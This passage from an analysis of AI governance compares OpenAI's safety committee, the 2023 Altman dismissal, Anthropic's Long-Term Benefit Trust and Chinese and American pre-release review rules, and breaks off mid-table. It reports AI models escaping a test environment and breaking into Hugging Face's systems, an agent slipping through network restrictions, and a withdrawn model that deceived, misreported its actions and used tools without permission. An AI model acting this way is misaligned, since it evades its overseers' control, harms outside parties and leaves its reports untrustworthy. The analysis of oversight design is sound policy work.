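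However, the two boards have almost the same members. In a review of how OpenAI had kept its commitments, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted ten directors of the nonprofit, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the company's board. To replace the company's board for defying the committee, the nonprofit's directors would have to vote to remove themselves. Since the committee's members come from the nonprofit's board, everyone on it except Kolter is also a director of the company whose models it reviews.

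The overlap also helps the committee in some ways. Its members learn about the company's plans through their regular work, and as company directors they can give management orders that the committee cannot. In both roles, they are legally bound to put the mission first on safety questions. If they take that duty seriously, the overlap partly makes up for the committee's inability to give orders. But they will have little reason to use the committee's power or the company board's against management if they think mainly as company directors.

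There are some grounds for worry that commercial interests will influence the committee's decisions. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead a bank and a financial services company that are OpenAI customers. The company's own board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence. The nonprofit also received about a quarter of the company's shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a right to more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The advocates fear that the right to more shares could make the nonprofit favour speed. The money is supposed to serve the mission, though, so a committee member could sincerely believe that a profitable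 release was good for humanity.

As a modest remedy, the attorneys general required at least one director besides Kolter to sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the reorganisation. The deadline was late October 2026, and as of early September OpenAI had not named anyone. People with dual roles would still dominate the nonprofit's board, but a second independent director could give Kolter an ally who had no part in running the company.

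Kolter's right to information has a similar limitation. He can sit in on the company's board meetings and read what its directors read, but he won't learn about an incident this way if managers don't tell the directors. This happened to the directors before 2023. They had every formal right to ask about the Indian test, but by the accounts above, Altman had not mentioned it. The nonprofit's separate right to access the company's research, models and employees to advance its mission may be more useful, since it could perhaps let the committee question researchers directly. Whether the committee does so is unknown.

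The 2025 terms give the committee outside support that the Deployment Safety Board lacked. The attorneys general can take legal action if OpenAI breaks its commitments, and in the advocates' view they could intervene if the committee let a dangerous model out for commercial reasons. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet officials from the two attorneys general's offices at least once a quarter. Nothing about the content of these meetings is public. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, but the first had not appeared by early September 2026. Not For Private Gain urged the company to explain in the report how the committee had used its powers.

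### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that the committee makes a difference. According to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed models. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

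In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a reviewer that can demand more research gets better evidence, so the delays caused by questions may matter more than the formal requests. Kolter's committee seems to have used its right to refuse as a way to get more evidence, and Kolter testified that OpenAI waited.

His testimony is still hard to weigh because it left out facts that would show how much influence the committee had. He did not say in public which models were delayed, for how long, or out of how many reviews. It is also not known whether OpenAI changed anything during the delays. A reported delay could mean that the committee asked for an extra week of tests on a model that was then released unchanged, or that it asked for stronger safeguards and got them after two months.

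Managers may not have pushed back because they accept that the committee has the last word. Or its requests may have been easy to meet, in which case nobody yet knows what would happen if it tried to stop a model on which the company's revenue depended. Managers might also have dealt with likely objections before the committee could raise them. The chair has some interest in describing his committee as effective, but he also had good reason to be careful about facts that the company's records could disprove.

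The committee may also lack the staff it needs to oversee OpenAI. Its members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the ones it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. It had no chief executive in September. The 2025 terms require the company to supply the nonprofit with staff and other resources at no cost, so the committee may be getting undisclosed help from OpenAI employees. Those employees would know the systems well but would be reviewing their own employer.

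Taylor's testimony suggests that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as a centre of technical expertise. Asked whether it had staff for AI safety research, he said the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This was a fair answer to a question about research, and it also describes the position of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss, who keeps the right to decide but has to rely on what her subordinates tell her. A few part-time directors can probably spot a gap in a safety report, but are much less likely to notice that the tests behind a complete-looking report were too easy.

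### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called the incident a potential loss-of-control "warning shot".

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. According to Not For Private Gain, which relied mostly on OpenAI's own disclosures, staff noticed in May that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating with one another, but did not understand what it meant. On June 27 OpenAI's incident responders connected suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company made repairs and restarted the tests on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face came soon afterwards. OpenAI took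 about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not been monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests.

None of these was a decision to release a model. If the committee's review begins when the company wants to release something, it may have had no proposal to review between May and July. Reviewing models only at release makes sense if a model is mostly harmless until customers can use it. That assumption was more reasonable when models only answered questions. A model that can act on computer networks can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, as it did here.

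The Delaware terms cover development as well as deployment, and they allow the committee to require safeguards. On a natural reading, it could have told OpenAI in late June to fix the test environment before continuing. But it needed to know about the problem to do so, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the main failure was that the committee wasn't informed. Its judgement or resources would be in question if it knew and let the tests go on. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident.

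Not For Private Gain believes the attack could have been foreseen and avoided, and suspects that the company's directors were not putting the mission first. That is possible, but the known facts do not prove it. Anthropic and Meta, which have different boards and no such committee, also found in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Incompetence and haste could explain all of these incidents, even if no director weighed safety against profit. The advocates reply that OpenAI's case was the most serious and the only one in which staff had found the problem early.

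If OpenAI had needed the committee's consent to test a model with dangerous cyber abilities, and again to restart such a test after a security failure, the July 7 restart would have had to wait for the committee's decision. The committee might still have approved it, since the company's responders had seen no need to stop the tests a few days earlier. But someone would have had to write down what had gone wrong and why the repairs were sufficient, and Kolter could have asked for more data, as he says he often does before a release.

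Reviewing every test would take a lot of work, because tests far outnumber model releases at a company like OpenAI. A part-time committee would soon approve them without reading much. A workable rule would have to cover only the most dangerous tests, and full-time staff would be needed to decide which ones those were.

### Two sets of rules for internal use

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires, and it applies to models used only inside the company as well as to released ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the newer one weaker in several respects.

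| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly outside its scope |
| Evaluation and stress tests by outsiders | OpenAI commits to them | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| A model reaches the "critical" level of danger | Further development stops | No equivalent rule |
| Who judges risks and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No equivalent role |

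California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework it has published under the state's law. OpenAI wrote the newer document to serve as that framework, so the rules with the clearest legal penalty contain the least about internal use. The older framework is still company policy, and OpenAI has acted on it. In August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of training and testing jobs for its Astra models paused until the jobs met stricter security requirements, because it had determined that the models might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity.

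But the Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for that level. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it. On August 7 it listed protections for Astra, including isolated test environments and extra monitoring. On August 18 it announced that it would update the framework, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. The updated framework had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review that month, so OpenAI was choosing the safeguards for its most dangerous model as it went along. The existing version dated from April 2025, before the reorganisation, and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

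This makes the committee's job harder, because without a published standard it has to argue each safeguard afresh with people who know more about the model than it does. With a standard, the committee could point to it when refusing, and the company would know in advance what it has to meet. The committee can still refuse, since its power does not depend on the framework's thresholds, but it has to rely more on its own judgement.

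### A model that management withdrew

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complicated tasks. But in internal tests it was more deceptive and did not always report its actions accurately, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. It also sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

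This was a bigger step than any delay Kolter described, and management apparently took it alone. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and credited the company for it.

The committee may still have influenced the withdrawal. Managers who expect a refusal have good reason to withdraw a model first, and it would have been awkward to bring Kolter a deceptive model two months after the Hugging Face disclosure. But OpenAI had other reasons to withdraw it. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work, and another incident after that summer would have been very damaging. Earlier in September, Altman had also joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures.

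Jackson objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A management decision also lasts only as long as management wants it to. Jain's team applied its bar in September, when the company was under intense scrutiny and had an older model to sell instead. The decision does not oblige OpenAI to apply the same bar next time, when a competitor might be ahead, and only the committee has a contractual right to insist on it.

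That right is clearest for releases. Jain also distinguished releases from other work, saying that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe everywhere but "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". For work inside the company, the known interventions have come from management. Shortly before the Astra decision, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company halted the training run and paused similar work with its most capable systems while it investigated. Management could also decide when to resume, unless the unpublished contract requires the committee's consent for that too.

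## Boards that can also appoint and remove: OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Kolter's committee at OpenAI can hold back a model, but it cannot replace the executives who want to release it. OpenAI's directors had that power in November 2023 and used it to dismiss the chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members choose directors but have no known right to refuse a release. The two cases help show how much an approval-only body would gain from the power to appoint and remove leaders.

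### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On November 17 the board dismissed Altman at a meeting that Brockman did not attend. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day. Mira Murati, who by Brockman's account was the only manager who had known beforehand, became interim chief executive.

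On November 18, news outlets reported that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted both men back. No deal followed at first, and on November 19 Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati. On November 20 Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there. That day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to every employee who wanted one.

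Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs in the settlement, though Altman rejoined the board later.

### Why the dismissal failed

The directors' legal power worked as intended, since Altman lost his job as soon as they voted. Three plausible reasons for the trouble that followed are that the directors knew too little, explained themselves badly, and depended on people and money they did not control.

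The directors certainly knew too little. They had learned late, or from people other than Altman, about matters such as Microsoft's test of an early GPT-4 in India. Toner testified in the 2026 trial that the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever, an insider, confided his concerns, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Sutskever wrote the board a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", which Altman denies. Poor information helps explain why the directors dismissed Altman, because asking a chief executive more questions is of little use if directors do not believe his answers, but it does not explain why they had to reverse the decision.

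The directors probably lost a good deal of support by explaining their decision poorly. Their statement gave no example of what Altman had done. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern, which is hard to describe in a press release. Employees saw a successful chief executive dismissed for reasons nobody would give them, and they wrote in a letter that the directors lacked the competence to oversee the company. Some might have refused to sign it if the board had described the Indian test.

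But Murati and Sutskever, the two people who least needed an explanation, also wanted Altman back and signed the letter. Murati knew first-hand about his dealings with the Deployment Safety Board, and Sutskever had written the memo. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati had a similar fear.

Their reasons suggest that dependence mattered most. The value of a dismissal, like that of a refusal in Romer and Rosenthal's model, depends on the fallback. The directors presumably thought they were choosing between OpenAI under Altman and OpenAI under somebody else. Microsoft changed the fallback over a weekend by offering people jobs. By November 20 the alternative to keeping Altman was a nonprofit in charge of a nearly empty company, with Altman and most of the staff doing the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no authority. For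 a director worried about safety, that could easily be worse than keeping him.

A better explanation could still have helped, because Microsoft's offer threatened the board only if employees were willing to accept it. The directors didn't legally need the staff's consent, but they needed it in practice and did nothing to win it beforehand.

A committee's decision to delay one model by two months would be very unlikely to make 670 people threaten to resign. Kolter met no resistance when his committee later asked for delays. But refusing a release would not have addressed the directors' complaint in 2023, which was that they could not trust what the chief executive told them.

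### How Anthropic's Trust chooses directors

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, planned a different arrangement from the start. The company's 2021 investment documents provided for a committee that would later elect directors. In 2023 the committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an experiment.

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors. Anthropic created a class of stock, Class T, that carries the right to elect and remove directors for certain seats, and gave all of it to the Trust. The stock pays nothing, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

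The Trust's share of the board was to grow in stages and reach a majority within four years. In 2024 it elected one of five directors, and the number was due to rise to two that July and three in November, according to a comment on the blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the Trust had the right to fill four. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous author loops (2026) worked out by elimination that Liddell was the Trust's choice.

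The fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned, presumably over a conflict of interest. The trustees had not filled it, so the Trust's directors had lacked a majority for at least four months. They held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Even with a full board, the Trust itself cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit noted in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. Its power is therefore weaker than the one OpenAI's board used in 2023, but probably easier to use, because Anthropic's employees are unlikely to threaten to resign over the removal of a part-time director.

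### What the November 2026 prospectus changed

The prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 describes a board on which the founders have more influence than before. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors who do not represent the Trust. The rules for the fourth Trust seat also changed. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the Trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove that person.

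| Who fills the seven seats | October 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust alone | 4 (one vacant) | 3 |
| The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Other shareholders | 3 | 3 (founders have 50.1% of the vote) |

News reports that credit the Trust with four of the seven board seats include the shared seat. The director in that seat has the deciding vote when the board is closely divided, and the Trust cannot appoint or remove that director on its own. The nominating committee therefore has, in effect, an approval right over the Trust's decisions about that seat.

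Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee. Companies with a controlling shareholder are exempt, and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a founder and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. The Trust's formal majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can block the Trust's fourth choice.

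A large enough supermajority of stockholders has always been able to change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case an untested structure went wrong, and the required supermajority rose as the Trust gained power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the Trust's outside lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this route and two others. Trustees and stockholders could amend the arrangement together, as could trustees and directors until the Trust gained its majority. But as of October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that may restrict whom the Trust can appoint had been published.

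Since the listing, dissolving the Trust has required all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder can therefore block this, which protects the Trust as long as the founders disagree about something important. If they are united, they may need only the employees' support to overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR how this might happen. The trustees might want to delay a very advanced model for a few months of tests, and the founders and employees could join forces to "neutralize their control rights".

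That would resemble the end of Altman's dismissal, except that OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave and Anthropic's could vote. They also have a lot of money at stake. NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, and each founder's at more than $20 billion. Employees would not necessarily vote for money over safety, since many joined because of the company's mission. Trustees who plan to oppose the founders should therefore first find out what the staff think, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

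The founders' special share will eventually disappear as they leave, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company after that. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board, including by outside investors.

### What the Trust can do about a dangerous model

None of Anthropic's published descriptions of the Trust gives it a right to approve releases or changes to the company's safety framework. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI". The company must tell the Trust in advance about certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but loops found only a right to notice in the company's charter. Trustees who object have to act through the directors. According to a blog post, *The Filing* by thesythesis.ai,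 the Trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. A critical review could give the trustees grounds to act before an accident.

Apart from choosing directors, the Trust is mainly an advisory body. Anthropic describes the trustees' work as selecting directors and advising the board and management. By late October 2026 the trustees were a global health leader, a national security expert, a legal scholar, a physicist and the economist Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees, had left. Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees could probably judge whether a chief executive is honest, but they would need expert help to judge a model.

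The Trust's lack of an approval right mattered in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The revision dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous capabilities, whatever its competitors were doing. Under the policy's rules, the board approved changes after consulting the Trust, so it could have adopted the revision even if every trustee had opposed it.

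The trustees could in principle have replaced directors until the board was willing to restore the old promise, but that would have meant a public fight with the founders over a policy already in force. If the revision had needed the Trust's consent, the trustees could have kept the old commitment in place by refusing. An approval right over rule changes has an advantage over one that covers releases, because a refusal leaves in place a rule the company has already accepted. A reviewer who likes that rule can therefore refuse without causing a crisis.

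The trustees might well have consented. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company thinks slowing down is useful only if the whole industry does it. A trustee could reasonably agree, because if one careful developer paused, a careless one might take the lead. But Anthropic would have had to convince the trustees before making the change, and might have had to offer something in return, such as a promise to pause if competitors did.

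On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. If he or a successor decides not to, the trustees' only formal remedy is to change the directors.

### Dismissal and refusal compared

The power to appoint and remove people is much broader than the power to approve or refuse proposals. A body can use it to respond to decisions that nobody thought to list as needing approval, and to dishonesty, neglect and incompetence. But using it is disruptive, and a body can rarely do so twice. A refusal affects one proposal and leaves everyone in their jobs, so a reviewer can refuse again the next month.

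The difference between the losses from a refusal and from a dismissal matters most when harm comes from many moderately bad decisions. Suppose a chief executive plans ten risky releases, each with an expected harm to the public of 20 units. Refusing a release loses 5 units through delayed benefits. Dismissing the chief executive loses 100 units in staff, money and time, but a careful successor would cancel any risky releases still to come.

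- Refusing all ten releases brings a net gain of 10 × (20 − 5) = 150.
- Dismissing the chief executive at the start brings (10 × 20) − 100 = 100.
- Dismissing the chief executive after five releases brings (5 × 20) − 100 = 0.

No single release would justify a dismissal, because 20 is far less than 100. The directors need to see a pattern first, and by the time they are sure of it, much of the harm has happened. OpenAI's board was in roughly this position. It acted on a pattern and then could not point to one decisive event.

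The example favours refusal because it assumes the reviewer recognises every risky release. A reviewer that catches only half of them gains 75, less than an early dismissal would gain, and it gains nothing if the chief executive releases the models without asking. The example also ignores deterrence. An executive who fears dismissal may never plan the risky releases, in which case the appointment power works without the losses a dismissal would cause. Since November 2023, though, executives have had good reason to doubt that such a threat is serious, at least if their staff and investors like them.

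### Is the appointment power enough?

The case for limiting Anthropic's Trust to choosing directors is that a board that can dismiss a chief executive can also order a delay. The Trust therefore does not need to review models itself if it picks directors who will review them properly. Trustees would also do this less well than directors, because they work part-time and mostly come from other fields. They could end up like the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, who lacks the time to check subordinates' proposals and so defers to them. Reviewing releases could also make trustees worse at their main job of choosing and removing directors. If they approve a model that later does great damage, they will find it awkward to remove directors for having approved it too.

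This is a good argument against asking trustees to vote on every release, but a less convincing one against giving them any approval rights at all. An approval right requires the company to ask its overseers, who have to find out about its plans themselves if they have only a general power to intervene. OpenAI's directors could legally have stopped the launch of ChatGPT, but by Zilis's account nobody had told them about it. If the launch had required their consent, somebody would have had to tell them or knowingly break a rule.

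An approval right also makes it easier for a board to dismiss an executive, because releasing a model after the board refused approval is a reason that employees and investors can understand and check. OpenAI's board would have been in a stronger position in 2023 if it could have given that reason instead of complaining of a lack of candour, though Microsoft could still have offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

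The power to appoint and remove people in turn protects the right to approve or refuse. When Microsoft tested the new Bing without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, the board could not respond because it had no power to punish anyone. People who know they could lose their jobs for bypassing a review are more likely to ask first. Reviewers need not hold the appointment power themselves, since courts and regulators can also threaten punishment, but someone has to be able to act against those who ignore a refusal.

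The power to approve or refuse and the power to appoint and remove may work best when different bodies hold them. Fan and Nguyen propose a law that would require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. If certain releases and all changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy needed that committee's consent, the Trust could concentrate on choosing the committee's members well and removing those who approved too easily. The trustees would not have to judge the models themselves, but they would need to see the committee's decisions and the evidence behind them, and to fill vacancies faster than they did in 2026.

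## Government approval before a model is released: China's filing system and the American proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to have their review bodies, whereas Chinese law requires the government to review most AI products before the public can use them. By the end of October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, had cleared 1,245 generative AI services, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The United States has no comparable law, and the main proposals in Congress would let the government stop a model only after its release.

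### How China clears a service

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which date from August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024) by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers involved in filings.

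A company that has developed or fine-tuned its own model, or that runs a model independently, needs a full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. An app that connects to a model already on file needs only a lighter registration with the local office. By the end of October, 955 apps and features had this registration.

1. The company tests its model and writes a self-assessment. It also submits its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
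2. It applies to the provincial office of the CAC and gives officials an account, so that they can question the model before the public can.
3. The application goes up to the national office. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the papers, and some said the CAC used outside testers.
4. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, as many times as it takes.
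5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's details. The company must display its filing number in the product, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) explains.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out what the company's own tests should contain. It lists 31 types of risk and calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them (CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). At least 90% of the model's sampled, unfiltered answers must be free of every listed risk. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. Some companies have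 prepared far more questions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model showed how much a developer can gain by designing its own test. The CAC limits this advantage by testing the model with its own secret questions. But the secrecy can also leave a developer unsure why its model failed. Euronews (2024) reported that one company told the Financial Times its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some guesswork. A developer in this position may fix the wrong thing, or make the model refuse far more than officials wanted.

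The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions roughly estimates that a full filing takes three to six months, and no other estimate is available. Some products have taken much longer to arrive. Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 but completed the Chinese filing for them only on July 8, 2026, according to etnet (2026). The review may not have caused the whole delay, since Apple also had to find a Chinese partner to supply some of the technology.

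### Is it a licence?

Scholars have disagreed about whether China's filing requirement works as a licence. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who cited lawyers' observations that many companies now merely register their assessments, with Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The wording of the rules supports Zhang's view, because their filing procedure comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after launch. But lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise said that officials test models before launch and hold some of them back, as they would under a licensing system.

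Later enforcement also supports Sheehan's view. The CAC can take down public services that have not filed, and app stores must check compliance before listing a service, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). A company might escape notice by launching an unfiled service on its own website, but it could not expect to build a large business that way.

Nobody outside the regulator knows how often it turns a model down, because it publishes only the services it has cleared. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, since the company can always change the model and apply again. An application can therefore wait indefinitely without being refused. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, about 45% of which had completed the filing. The regulator had not necessarily held back the rest. Academic institutions, for example, had developed 60 of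 the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

The number of filings raises doubts about how thorough the reviews are. The CAC cleared 446 services in 2025, about 37 a month, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Between July and October 2026 it cleared 257, about 64 a month. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was already struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models. Unless it has since hired many more reviewers or found quicker ways to test, each model now gets less attention, much as in Aghion and Tirole's example of the overloaded boss.

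### What the Chinese review leaves out

The review is mostly about content. Of the 31 risks in the standard, eight are violations of what it calls socialist core values, which include inciting people to overthrow the state but also promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice.

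None of the 31 refers to a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape its developer's control. Officials could presumably treat instructions for a weapon as content that endangers national security. But a test of written answers is a poor way to find out what an AI agent can do with access to a network. Companies must also check their models for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, but they do this checking themselves. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes control of information as the government's top priority, with lighter duties before release for other risks.

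The 2023 rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore, without filing anything under these rules, run an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Under the standard, a company should repeat its own assessment after an important update to a cleared model.

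The CAC also takes enforcement action, so it is not an approval-only body. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (July 2026). The number of products is over ten times the number of services the CAC has ever cleared. Because the same officials can punish a company after it passes the filing, it is risky to prepare a model for the test and then loosen it. The filing system would probably work less well without this power to punish.

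### What the American states can do

Three American states have laws aimed at the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They rely mainly on published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

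None of these duties requires a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model. A developer that publishes its framework, files its reports and follows its own rules can release a model that state officials consider dangerous. It is less certain what a state could do about a developer that broke its own framework. An attorney general might ask a court to hold back the release, but the usual penalty is a fine, and the fines are small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Every developer above that revenue threshold takes in more than $1 million in an average day.

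### Two federal plans for stopping a model

The leading federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. These verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

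The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing certain acts without human oversight, such as a cyberattack, or evading human control. A risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending.

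The Secretary could then suspend the model without going to court. The first step is a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

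These deadlines favour release. If the Secretary does not issue a final order in time, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. An overworked department that missed a deadline could therefore be unable to restrict a dangerous model.

In October 2026 Politico reported on a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the thresholds are similar, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, and evaluators would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model and could not do so on its own, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts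 dangerous AI* also reported. The evaluators would register with Commerce, but The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that they would not need a licence.

| | China's filing | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
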